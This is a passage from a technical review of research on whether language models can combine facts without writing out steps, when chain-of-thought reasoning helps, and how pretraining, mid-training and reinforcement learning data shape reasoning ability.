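Wang and colleagues explain the change from memorising to combining facts by how much each solution has to store. With 38,000 facts and 7.2 two-hop examples for each, a model that memorises everything must store 311,600 items. A model that combines facts needs at most two copies of each fact, one in the lower layers for the first hop and one in the upper layers for the second, or 76,000 items in total. Training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours the solution that stores less. Stronger weight decay made the change happen sooner, as this explanation predicts.

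If this explanation is right, the ratio of two-hop examples to single facts should also matter more than the amount of data. Adding entities at a fixed ratio did not change how quickly the model began to generalise relative to how quickly it fitted the training data. When the ratio was raised to 18, the model reached 96.7% accuracy on new questions before it had finished fitting its training data.

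But the ability did not extend to facts that the model had seen only on their own. Wang and colleagues kept 5% of the facts out of the two-hop examples, and even after 2 million training steps the model failed on questions that combined these facts with each other. Zhang and colleagues later used the same design and traced this failure to the second hop.

Wang and colleagues also trained a model to compare two entities, for example by age, and here it did generalise to facts it had seen only on their own. Both tasks use two facts, but to compare ages the model can look up both at once in the same lower layers, so it needs only one copy of each. The other task is harder because the model must use the result of one lookup as the input to another.

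### People who never appear in a composed sentence

These experiments used arbitrary tokens instead of sentences. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in English with 100,000 invented people. Each person had a friend, an enemy and six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer. The training text contained five versions of each person's biography.

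Karmim and colleagues split the people into two groups of 50,000, keeping each person in the same group as their friends and enemies. Both groups appeared in biographies, and for one of them, the composed group, they added text that combined two facts. The held-out group appeared only in biographies. After pretraining the model on this data, they fine-tuned it on questions about three-quarters of the composed group and tested it on the rest of that group and on the held-out group.

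The added text came in nine formats, some written as sentences and others as structured records. Explicit versions named the bridge entity, which implicit versions left out. The table gives the results for the smallest GPT-2, rounded to whole percentages.

| Text added for the composed group | Example | Two-hop accuracy, composed group | Two-hop accuracy, held-out group | Single-fact accuracy, held-out group |
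|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records of single facts | Marcus Halloway; birthday; June 14, 1967 | 1% | 1% | 97% |
| Implicit sentences | Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford. | 54% | 1% | 75% |
| Explicit sentences | Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford. | 2% | 2% | 89% |
| Implicit records | Marcus Halloway; friend's birth city; Ashford | 71% | 1% | 40% |
| Explicit records | Marcus Halloway; friend; Delia Crane; birth city; Ashford | 2% | 2% | 37% |
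| Implicit and explicit records | | 69% | 1% | 48% |
| Implicit and explicit sentences | | 68% | 1% | 79% |
| All four two-hop formats | | 76% | 1% | 82% |
| All four, and records of single facts | | 71% | 1% | 80% |

No format helped the held-out group. Forgetting can't explain this, although the added text displaced some of the biographies. With all four two-hop formats, the model still recalled 82% of single facts about held-out people. When it knew both facts needed for a two-hop question, it answered correctly 60% of the time for the composed group's test people and never for the held-out group. A model of the same size with a Llama-style architecture gave similar results.

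Training only on sentences that name the bridge entity, here Delia Crane, didn't teach the model two-hop reasoning. In these explicit sentences, the model can predict "Ashford" from her name, which the test question doesn't contain. In an implicit sentence, which leaves out her name, the model has to predict "Ashford" from "Marcus Halloway's friend".

However, the implicit sentence also states the answer to a two-hop question, so a model could do well on the composed group by remembering such sentences, without looking up Delia Crane. Karmim and colleagues suggest that the added text creates associations specific to each person instead of a reusable way of combining facts. Three-hop accuracy stayed at 1% to 2% for everyone, which fits this interpretation. The 76% is therefore best read as an upper limit on how often the model composed two facts.

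Fine-tuning could not easily make up for examples missing from pretraining. When the pretraining text contained only biographies, training small additions to the weights on two-hop questions raised accuracy for the composed group to 8%. Updating all the weights raised it to 99%, but the model then lost nearly all its stored facts about the held-out group. Models with 354 and 774 million parameters also scored about 1% on two-hop questions about the held-out group when only the small additions were trained.

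### Facts learned in separate documents

Karmim and colleagues trained their models only on invented biographies. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) instead fine-tuned general-purpose models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 invented pairs of facts. One fact in each pair said whom a character had married, and the other said where the spouse was born.

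For 450 pairs of facts, the training data also included the two-hop question, answered both with and without a chain of thought. For the other 243 pairs, it included only the individual facts, in separate documents. The models recalled these facts almost perfectly and answered most of the two-hop questions when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. In the two open models, the correct answer was no more probable than an answer taken at random from another question.

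The studies of small models would predict this failure, because the 243 test pairs had never appeared in a composed question. The ratio of composed to single facts was also low, at one to two in the demonstrated pairs. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that this may have put too little pressure on the models to learn to combine facts.

In one experiment with Llama 3 8B, researchers stored the spouses in lower layers and the birthplaces in higher ones, so that the model could look them up in that order. Accuracy stayed near chance. If a random order of storage had been the only problem, the model should have answered about half the questions correctly even without this help. Training the model to represent the spouse in layer 10 also failed, since the effect didn't extend to new questions.

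Storing the birthplaces in higher layers may have failed because the training questions named the spouse, whereas a two-hop question requires the model to look up the spouse first. Zhang and colleagues had more success training the upper layers of a small model on hidden states. The method in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* stored new facts in a form that a second lookup can use, and the model combined these facts more often than facts it already knew.

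Balesni and colleagues did get models to combine facts in three situations:

- **Both facts in one training document.** Accuracy rose above chance. But the character's name and the spouse's birthplace then appeared together, so the model could have linked them directly.
- **Both facts in the prompt.** The model did not have to recall either fact from its weights, and attention could reach both.
- **One new fact and one familiar one.** The researchers taught Llama 3 8B facts such as an invented person's favourite programming language, then asked who created that language. Averaged over 17 sets of such facts, it answered about 20% of two-hop questions immediately.

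The last result is the strongest evidence of real composition, because no earlier text could have linked the invented person to the answer. The model knew only about 65% of the second facts, so 20% is nearly a third of what was possible. Balesni and colleagues do not explain why a familiar second fact makes such a difference, but the pattern fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that a fact never composed in training can serve as the first hop but not as the second. Training on ordinary text may already have stored the creator of a well-known language in the upper layers.

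### Predicting every token

Wang and colleagues' model learned to predict only the last token of each example, whereas a language model learns to predict every token. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* tests whether this difference matters, using two separate invented worlds. The training data included every individual fact from both worlds but two-hop sentences from only one. The test consisted of two-hop questions about the other world.

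In the invented sentence "Anna's mother's employer is Corvex", where Anna's mother is Beth, the word after "Anna's mother's" is "employer", so next-token training pushes the model to predict a relation at that point. This conflicts with composing the facts, which requires the model to produce Beth there.

Three ordinary designs answered almost none of the test questions, however they were trained: an eight-layer transformer, a looped transformer, and an existing looped design that feeds its predictions back in. The paper therefore introduces a family of looped transformers called Baton, which run four layers twice. Between runs, the model converts its prediction at each position into a weighted average of token vectors and places it in an extra slot, which works rather like a written step that never appears in the output. If the first run predicts Beth, the second receives almost the same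 vector as if the text had named her.

The three Baton models differ in where they compute the bridge. Baton-H uses the ordinary hidden state, which must also predict the next word, while Baton-Q and Baton-Q₀ use a separate stream that makes no prediction itself. Baton-Q places the slot one position earlier than Baton-Q₀, so it can copy the answer to a single-fact sentence from its first run instead of repeating the lookup.

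| Model | Trained on answers only: peak accuracy, then final | Trained on every token: peak accuracy, then final |
|---|---|---|
| Baton-H | 100%, at least 96% | 0%, 0% |
| Baton-Q | 85%, 29% | 69%, 12% |
| Baton-Q₀ | 99%, 99% | 78%, 49% |

When Baton-H no longer had to predict the conflicting target "employer" at that position, its peak accuracy rose from 0% to 93%, but accuracy fell to 6% by the end of training. Baton-Q₀ also lost much of its ability when it trained on every token. Late in training it still found the bridge for most questions and recalled every individual fact, so the decline occurred in the second lookup. The paper traces the decline partly to learning to predict the other words in two-hop sentences, but has no explanation for how this damages the lookup.

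These models had at most a few million parameters, and their training sentences all followed a single template. In the world whose training data included two-hop sentences, there were only two of them for each fact. The paper cites other looped models that succeeded with about 6.8 and 12.6 two-hop facts per single fact, so the ordinary looped model may have had too few examples.

Models trained to predict every token can still learn to compose facts. Yao and colleagues' models were trained this way and reached 100%, but on facts that had already appeared in composed questions during training. The Baton results suggest that next-token training makes the skill harder to extend to other facts and harder to keep.

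### Removing a written chain

Developers can teach a model to write out its steps and then remove them, rather than showing it only questions and answers. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), cited by Balesni and colleagues, gradually removed steps from worked arithmetic problems until only a small fraction of the written reasoning remained.

Coconut's training removes written steps in a similar way but replaces them with continuous thoughts. This method doesn't, so the model has to compute the missing steps in fewer passes. The method is also a kind of curriculum, although Yao and colleagues' curriculum used easier questions and no written chains.

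This is consistent with the limits on what a single pass can compute, because integer multiplication is in TC0. A person multiplying two three-digit numbers by hand works out nine products of digits one at a time, but none depends on another, so a machine can compute them all at once. Circuits with majority gates can then add the results in a constant number of rounds, even though carries make addition look more sequential.

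A model that has learned to multiply without writing out the steps may therefore be using a parallel method instead of carrying out those steps silently. Balesni and colleagues make the same point about arithmetic in general, and contrast it with two-hop questions, where the second lookup depends on the result of the first.

A model of fixed depth can't solve problems outside TC0 at every length without written steps. These problems probably include following some chains of relations. Yao and colleagues note that if each relation is a suitable rearrangement of five entities, following the chain is equivalent to tracking five objects as they are shuffled.

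### From invented worlds to ordinary text

The finding most likely to carry over is that knowing two facts isn't enough for a model to combine them without written steps. This holds for arbitrary tokens and English sentences, in models of very different sizes, and whether the model has to write every token or only an answer. The explanation based on layers also has some support outside invented worlds. Zhang and colleagues tested their model with shared layers on natural-language questions built from Wikidata. It correctly answered 79% of questions whose second fact had never appeared in a composed example, and 66% of those where neither fact had.

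The precise data budgets are much less likely to carry over to ordinary text. Yao and colleagues assigned facts at random and used every combination of relations equally. In ordinary text, some combinations, such as the capital of a person's home country, are far more common than others, and facts often help predict one another. A model could learn the common combinations well without seeing a fixed share of all possible ones. Familiar facts also appear in many contexts, sometimes as part of a composed phrase. Karmim and colleagues say it remains open whether related facts that occur together in long documents can replace deliberately composed examples.

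Results from larger models are mixed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered familiar two-hop questions almost perfectly, so ordinary training data can evidently be enough when the facts are well known. But Allen-Zhu's 8B models, after at least a trillion tokens, did little or no better than chance on two-hop questions about birth years stated in the prompt. The models also differ in size and design, so neither result shows that training data was the cause.

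Balesni and colleagues warn against drawing general conclusions from tests with either real or invented facts, since real facts allow shortcuts and a model may fail with invented facts because they were taught in an unnatural way. In their experiments, the same model scored about 0% when it had learned the second fact in fine-tuning and about 20% when it had learned it in pretraining. On current evidence, a model is most likely to need a written step when the second fact is rare or new to it, even if it can state that fact perfectly when asked.

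## Training data for writing useful steps

When a model can't combine two facts in one pass, it can write down the intermediate answer and continue from there. This works only if the model has learned from its training data which step to write and how to get from that step to the next. It can learn this even if the final answer never appears in the data.

### Estimating through an intermediate variable

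Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) argue in *Why think step by step?* that written steps help a model connect things that don't appear together in its training text. The Wikipedia page on France names its capital, and the page on Paris describes the city's climate, but the page on France probably doesn't mention it. A model trained on these pages is more likely to answer a question about the climate of France's capital correctly if it first writes "Paris".

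The simplest version has three variables, A, B and C, each of which is 0 or 1. Some training texts show A with B and others show B with C, but none shows A with C, and A affects C only through B. Suppose that A is 1 half the time and that B has the same value as A in 90% of cases. C is 1 in 80% of cases when B is 1, but in only 10% when B is 0. The texts are enough to learn both links, which together give

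P(C = 1 | A = 1) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73

A model can reach this figure by writing a value for B, predicting C from it, and averaging over several attempts. If it predicts C directly from A, it has no examples of A and C together, so it may just predict the overall rate at which C is 1, which is 45%.

Prystawski and colleagues prove that, in a chain of such variables, going through the intermediate ones gives a less biased estimate for any pair that never appears together in training. The proof assumes that training includes a penalty that pushes every prediction towards treating all values as equally likely. When two variables appear together, the data partly counteract the penalty, so the model learns a weakened version of their true relationship. When they never do, only the penalty affects the direct prediction, so going through the intermediate variables preserves some information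 about the relationship that the direct prediction lacks. The proof doesn't explain why the direct predictions in their experiments matched overall frequencies instead of treating all values as equally likely, as in the example above.

### When written steps stop helping

To test the idea, Prystawski and colleagues trained ten-layer transformers on invented worlds of 100 two-valued variables joined by random links. Each training sample showed one variable and those within a few links of it, with about a fifth left out at random. In each world, 25 pairs of strongly related but unlinked variables never appeared in the same sample. After training, the models had to estimate the probability of one variable's value in such a pair, given the other's value.

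Writing out the relevant intermediate variables made the models' estimates much more accurate, but writing out irrelevant ones didn't. The models did almost as well when they chose the intermediate variables themselves. The number of variables they wrote had little relation to accuracy.

The benefit disappeared in three situations:

- **The two variables had appeared together in training.** Direct predictions were then almost perfect, so there was nothing for the steps to add.
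- **Each sample contained nearly every variable.** Direct and step-by-step estimates for the held-out pairs improved slowly and at the same rate.
- **The samples grouped the wrong variables.** When each sample showed variables that were close together in a different world, they mostly had little influence on one another. The models learned few reliable links, so they had no good steps to write.

Local samples also made learning faster. A model trained on them and allowed to write steps closely matched the true probabilities after about 120 million tokens. An identical model that answered directly needed over three times as much training to do as well, even though it trained on complete samples that included the test pairs.

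That last result shows that a single pass had enough layers to compute the relationship, so the locally trained models needed written steps because of gaps in their data. It may also explain why sentences naming the bridge entity didn't teach Karmim and colleagues' models to answer immediately, even though those sentences are useful for written reasoning, where they supply the links that the chain follows.

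These worlds are much simpler than ordinary text, and their steps are just values of variables. To solve an equation, a model also needs a method.

### Methods and facts in pretraining data

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) looked for the source of such methods in the training data of two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They asked each model 40 factual questions and had it solve 40 simple mathematics problems in writing. The problems involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, or linear equations.

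For each response, the researchers estimated the influence of 5 million documents sampled from the pretraining data. A document's influence is how much the response's probability would change if training had given that document slightly more weight. Calculating this exactly would require retraining the model for every document, so they used an approximation. They checked the method on a fine-tuned model, where removing the most influential documents and retraining lowered accuracy more than removing random ones.

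A document that influenced the model's solution to one slope problem tended to influence its solutions to other slope problems with different numbers. Factual questions mostly showed no such pattern, and neither did control questions that looked like the mathematics problems but needed no reasoning. Individual documents usually had less influence on the worked solutions than on factual answers.

Ruis and colleagues then searched each question's 500 most influential documents for its answer. For the smaller model, they found the answer for 55% of the factual questions but only two of the mathematics problems. For the larger model, they found it for 30% of the factual questions and none of the mathematics problems. Documents outside the top 500 contained intermediate results for 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems, so the answers weren't simply missing from the sample. Explanations of the method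 did rank highly. The top 100 documents included code or formulas for calculating a slope for 16 of the 20 slope problems with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one.

This is good evidence that the models didn't look up their solutions, at least for simple problems they could already solve reliably. But the sample was only a small part of the training data, and rare documents outside it might have had more influence. The estimates also ignored attention and fine-tuning. Code was overrepresented both among the documents that made the solutions more likely and among those that made them less likely, so the result doesn't clearly support adding more code.

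Later work partly supports this. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applied a similar method to fine-tuning data and found that difficult math and code examples had the most influence on mathematical reasoning, while easy coding tasks had the most influence on reasoning about code.

A more direct test is to change the data and measure the effect. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) started training on sequences generated by simple algorithms, which contain no facts about the world. Making these the first 0.1% to 0.3% of the training data improved later learning of language, code and mathematics in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026), brief initial training on an abstract memory task improved small models' answers to multi-hop questions. Such data can evidently prepare a model to reason, although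 it is very different from the worked methods that Ruis and colleagues found.

### Why two similar models learned differently

A model that has seen many methods may still not use them well when it writes its own chain of thought. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues trained two models with about 3 billion parameters each, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, using the same reinforcement learning on Countdown. In this game, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similar, low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%.

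The researchers looked for four habits in the models' written solutions: checking results, abandoning an approach that isn't working, setting intermediate goals, and working backwards from the target. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama. This matters because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what appears in successful attempts. Making the model larger wasn't enough to produce the habits, since even the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 rarely abandoned a failing approach.

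To test whether the habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on a small set of Countdown solutions before reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote these solutions to display particular habits.

| Examples shown to Llama first | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| none | about 30% |
| an empty chain of thought, or placeholder tokens of the same length as the full solutions | about 30% to 35% |
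| solutions with all four habits | about as good as Qwen or better |
| solutions with all four habits but wrong answers | the same as with correct answers |

The placeholder result shows that Llama needed more than extra tokens. The result with wrong answers suggests that the model learned a way of searching, which reinforcement learning could then improve by rewarding the searches that succeeded. But a solution with a wrong final answer can still contain many correct calculations, so this result doesn't show that accuracy is unimportant throughout the chain. During reinforcement learning, Llama checked its work and changed approach more often, but set fewer goals and worked backwards less.

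Because these examples all came from the game itself, Gandhi and colleagues repeated the test with general mathematical text. Few of the documents they sampled showed checking or changes of approach. They collected one set rich in the four habits and another with almost none, then had a larger Qwen model rewrite both in the same question-and-answer format. Each set contained 8.3 million tokens. After further training on the first set, Llama improved through reinforcement learning about as much as Qwen, but it improved little after training on the second.

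This is the clearest of these experiments because the amount and format of the data were the same and only the habits differed, but it covers just one game and one size of model. Which habits are useful probably depends on the task, and trying many combinations and checking them help particularly in Countdown.

### Adding reasoning data earlier

Developers now train models on worked reasoning well before reinforcement learning. Many do this in mid-training, a stage after general pretraining in which the model still learns to predict the next token, but on more carefully selected data. According to the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), reasoning data made up the largest share of that model's 1.15 trillion mid-training tokens.

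*Front-Loading Reasoning* (Akter, Prabhumoye et al., 2025) tested the effect of adding such data from the start. The researchers pretrained four 8-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens each. One saw only general text, including mathematics and code. For the other three, questions with worked answers made up 20% of the data. The researchers then fine-tuned all four on the same high-quality solutions. The table gives average scores, which come from different tests at each stage.

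| Reasoning data in pretraining | After pretraining | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| none | 52.7 | 29.9 |
| small, high-quality set | 55.0 | 37.3 |
| large, varied set | 64.1 | 46.7 |
| both sets | 64.1 | 51.0 |

Doubling the fine-tuning data for the first model raised its score only to 34.0. After reinforcement learning, it solved 12% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 45% for the model pretrained on both sets. Akter and colleagues conclude that later training can't make up for missing reasoning data in pretraining.

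The experiment doesn't fully support this conclusion, because it matched the total number of pretraining tokens but not the amount of reasoning data. The three models with reasoning data saw about 200 billion tokens of it in pretraining, and the extra fine-tuning probably added much less. The small set had only 1.2 million examples, so the model trained on it must have seen each one many times. This repetition may be why it gained less.

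Variety mattered less in fine-tuning. The models pretrained on reasoning data averaged 45.0 after fine-tuning on the small, high-quality set but only 31.5 after fine-tuning on the large, varied one.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, set out to match computation instead. They pretrained a model with 100 million parameters on artificial word problems that needed 2 to 10 operations. They then divided a fixed budget between mid-training and reinforcement learning, both on problems with 11 to 14 operations. To compare the two, they converted reinforcement learning into an equivalent number of training tokens:

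tokens ≈ 5/3 × problems × attempts per problem × tokens per attempt

On new problems with 11 to 14 operations, spending 80% of the budget on mid-training and 20% on reinforcement learning gave the best accuracy on a single attempt. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, spending most of the budget on reinforcement learning worked better, but some mid-training still helped. Combining the two beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on these harder problems.

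The budgets may not have been as equal as intended. If each of the 100 training batches contained 1,024 different problems, with six attempts of 2,048 tokens per problem, reinforcement learning alone would use about 2.1 billion tokens by this formula, while mid-training alone used 1 billion. That would make mid-training's success on the easier problems more impressive but weaken the case for reinforcement learning on the harder ones.

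Results from larger models also favour mid-training. *PRISM* (2026) applied the same reinforcement learning to models from four families with and without mid-training. Most stayed near zero on AIME problems without mid-training but made large, steady gains with it. The exception was Nemotron-H, which made moderate progress without mid-training, possibly because its pretraining data contained more mathematics. The mid-trained models also received more training overall, so these comparisons don't separate the effect of the reasoning data from that of more computation.

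Developers can also add reasoning to ordinary text. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) adds generated explanations to existing documents and reports consistent gains in training runs of up to 100 billion tokens. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), models mid-trained on text with added reasoning did substantially better after the same reinforcement learning than models mid-trained on the raw text. The method in *RLP* (2025) needs no separate explanations. During pretraining, the model writes a short chain of thought before predicting the next token of a document, and gets a reward based on how much the chain improved the prediction.

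### Does reinforcement learning create new reasoning?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches models new ways to reason or only makes them choose more reliably among those they already have. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. If the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) solves a problem in at least one of many attempts, it could already find a solution without that training.

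Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the main case for selection in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* Across several model families and benchmarks, models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models when given one attempt, but the base models matched or overtook them when given many. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found the same pattern in a single run with Qwen3-14B, whose pass@1 rose by 2.1 percentage points while its pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%.

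*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model solved only after reinforcement learning, but the base model solved all of them within 64 attempts. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), training on one problem improved mathematical reasoning, though one problem can hardly teach much new mathematics.

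There is also a theoretical reason to expect selection. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, cites a proof that the standard methods can't make progress if the base model never produces a correct answer, because there is nothing to reward. It adds that training on solutions from a stronger model, by contrast, can increase pass@k. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) similarly found that its larger models solved the most puzzles in 16 attempts after imitating written reasoning, but did worse on a single attempt than models trained only on the answers.

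*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) provides the most striking evidence that reinforcement learning can give a model new abilities. On one family of artificial programming puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of the 100 test puzzles, with 128 attempts at each. After several stages of reinforcement learning, it solved them all. This is consistent with the proof, because an attempt counted as a failure unless it passed every check, and the training may have built on partly correct programs. The starting model had already been through instruction training, so the experiment doesn't show what a base model could learn.

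Zhang, Neubig and Yue attribute much of the disagreement to problem difficulty. For problems with 2 to 10 operations, which their model had practised in pretraining, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. For longer problems, it raised pass@128 by up to 42 percentage points when the training problems were just beyond what the model had practised. The researchers counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, so lucky guesses can't account for the gains. Standard mathematics and coding benchmarks are probably more like the shorter problems, since pretraining data covers those subjects heavily.

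The two views also differ less than they seem to, because making familiar steps more reliable can let a model solve new problems. Suppose a solution takes 30 steps and a model gets each step right 80% of the time. It will complete the solution about once in 800 attempts, so it will usually fail even if it gets 128 tries. If reinforcement learning raises the reliability of each step to 95%, the model will succeed about once in five attempts. Training has only made the model choose correct steps more often, but the model can now solve problems that it almost never solved before.

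Reinforcement learning failed when the basic steps were missing. Zhang, Neubig and Yue pretrained models on problems of up to 20 operations set in one context, such as a zoo, and varied how many two-operation problems they included from a second context, such as a school. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on problems of every length in both contexts. When the second context made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, the models didn't learn to solve its longer problems. When it made up 1%, they learned to solve its problems of up to 20 operations, although the pretraining data had included only two-operation problems from that context.

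## Which tasks need intermediate steps

A model gains little from writing intermediate steps, even good ones, if it could have answered just as well without them. How much it gains should depend on what the task demands, and we can partly predict the gain from the limits on a single forward pass.

### Three kinds of demand

Some tasks mainly need recall, such as giving the year a person was born. Others mainly need parallel work, such as counting the vowels in a sentence. A third kind needs a chain of steps in which each step uses the result of the previous one. For example, a short program might start with x = 7 and repeat one instruction 20 times: if x is odd, triple it and add one, otherwise halve it. With no obvious shortcut, a person would have to work out all 20 values. If the instruction were "add three" instead, they could calculate 7 + 20 × 3 directly, even though the program looks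 just as sequential.

| Demand | Example | Predicted effect of written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | the year someone was born | none, because one lookup fits in one pass |
| Parallel work | counting vowels, adding two numbers | little, if the model has learned a parallel method |
| Dependent updates | executing a program | large, and larger with more updates |

Most real tasks combine these demands. A question about a historical period might need two recalled dates and a subtraction.

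### The pattern in 2024

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons between chain-of-thought prompts and prompts for an immediate answer, from 110 papers at three conferences. A chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as tracking objects or sorting words), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score rose only from 56.1 to 56.8.

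The researchers' own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets gave similar results. Gains reached 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems, while scores for common sense and reading comprehension hardly changed. On MMLU, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions with an equals sign in the question or the model's response. This measure partly reflects how the model answered, since a response can contain an equals sign when the question doesn't.

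Multi-hop questions fit the pattern less well. Ten of the 14 models improved consistently on StrategyQA, a test designed for breaking questions into parts, but the models showed no overall gain on MuSiQue, another multi-hop test.

Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution to find out where the gains came from. They had models turn each problem into a formal plan, such as a Python program, and then either give the answer immediately, work through the plan in writing or pass it to ordinary software. On many datasets, most of the improvement came from working through the steps and little from having a plan, as the prediction about dependent updates suggests. The software usually carried out the steps better than the model did.

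### What reasoning models changed

Most of that evidence comes from models that wrote a chain of thought because the prompt asked for one. Reasoning models are trained much more to use one, and many have a setting that turns it off, so researchers can compare the same weights with and without it. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison on easy questions, such as converting a metre to centimetres, and hard ones, such as finding the shortest path through a maze.

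| Model | Easy questions, reasoning off and on | Hard questions, reasoning off and on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 89.0%, 93.8% | 6.9%, 29.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 95.9%, 98.1% | 14.0%, 47.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 96.9%, 98.3% | 18.9%, 55.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.4%, 99.3% | 32.1%, 58.3% |

Aggarwal and colleagues chose the questions in a way that exaggerates this contrast. They kept a general-knowledge question in the easy set only if another model answered it correctly in all eight attempts. They kept a hard task only if the smallest Qwen3 model with reasoning beat the largest without it by more than 10 points. With reasoning off, the models still wrote about 1,500 to 2,200 tokens per hard question, so the last column compares short chains of reasoning with long ones.

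Reasoning can also help outside mathematics and logic. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) scored models' predictions by R², the share of the variation in results that the predictions explain. Raising the reasoning level from lowest to highest increased R² from 0.35 to 0.49 for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 0.28 to 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra, but made little difference for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The improvement was clearly above zero for Astra and nearly so for Opus 5.5.

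*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that reasoning made Qwen3 about 5 points more accurate at forecasting which research ideas would succeed. A chain-of-thought prompt lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1, an older model, from 30% to 27%, but on a second test set its accuracy rose from 13% to 36% with reasoning. Such a large reversal suggests that the prompt or answer format affected these scores.

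The prediction about recall has been the least accurate. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni et al., 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B on factual questions, most of which required only one lookup. All three models had higher pass@k scores with reasoning on, for any number of attempts up to 100, and some scores nearly doubled. Reasoning helped no more on questions labelled as complex than on simple ones, although there were too few complex questions for a precise comparison.

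### A direct test of serial depth

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) tested the prediction about dependent updates on three models that had no separate reasoning mode. The benchmarks were GSM8K, MATH, MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and HumanEval (short Python functions). One prompt asked for a direct answer and limited its length, and the other asked for a chain of thought of up to 2,048 tokens. Each result covers 800 questions, or 164 for HumanEval.

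| Benchmark | Cap on direct answer | Qwen2.5 7B, direct and with chain | Llama 3.1 8B, direct and with chain | Qwen2.5 32B, direct and with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 32 tokens | 23.1%, 91.1% | 13.8%, 73.6% | 39.9%, 93.8% |
| MATH | 64 tokens | 16.8%, 84.3% | 4.7%, 63.3% | 31.9%, 87.3% |
| MMLU | 32 tokens | 74.1%, 78.7% | 68.8%, 71.3% | 82.0%, 84.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 32 tokens | 90.5%, 90.5% | 82.2%, 85.5% | 94.5%, 95.2% |
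| HumanEval | 256 tokens | 74.4%, 45.7% | 51.8%, 61.0% | 62.2%, 85.4% |

The models scored between 68% and 95% on MMLU and ARC with only 32 tokens, and a chain of thought added at most 4.6 points. A chain of thought added 54 to 68 points on the two mathematics benchmarks. The gains were about as large on GSM-Symbolic, a version of GSM8K with different names and numbers, so the models hadn't simply memorised solutions that they could reproduce only in writing.

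Comparing problems within a benchmark gives better evidence about depth. On GSM8K, the 32B model's direct answers were right for 54% of problems with up to three calculations, 18% of those with four to six, and 7% of those with seven or more. With a chain of thought, its accuracy stayed above 91% in all three groups. This pattern is expected if the model can do a few dependent calculations in its hidden states but not a longer sequence. However, problems with more calculations are probably harder in other ways too, and only 14 problems had seven or more.

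But serial depth can't easily explain the whole gain. Even on GSM8K problems with a single calculation, a chain raised the 32B model's accuracy from 54% to 98%. Some of these calculations may contain more than one operation, but a 44-point gain on such short problems suggests that the chain also helps in other ways, perhaps by helping the model interpret the question.

Kurtulush reports the same decline with depth on HumanEval, but this seems to be an error. The paper's direct-answer scores for problems of different depths average 15.9%, which was the 32B model's overall score before a scoring correction raised it to 62.2%.

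### Why a token cap doesn't isolate one pass

A 28-layer model such as Qwen2.5 7B can use up to 32 × 28 = 896 layers in sequence over a 32-token answer, and 32 tokens are enough to write "48 ÷ 2 = 24, 48 + 24 = 72". The instruction to answer directly discourages the model from writing such steps, but the 32-token cap doesn't prevent it. Kurtulush acknowledges that the cap only rules out a long written workspace, and that the longer condition also gives the model more computation of every kind.

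The problem is greatest for HumanEval, because the function the model writes can carry intermediate results from one line to the next. The two conditions therefore compare writing code directly with explaining first. Explaining first lowered the 7B model's score by 29 points and raised the 32B model's by 23.

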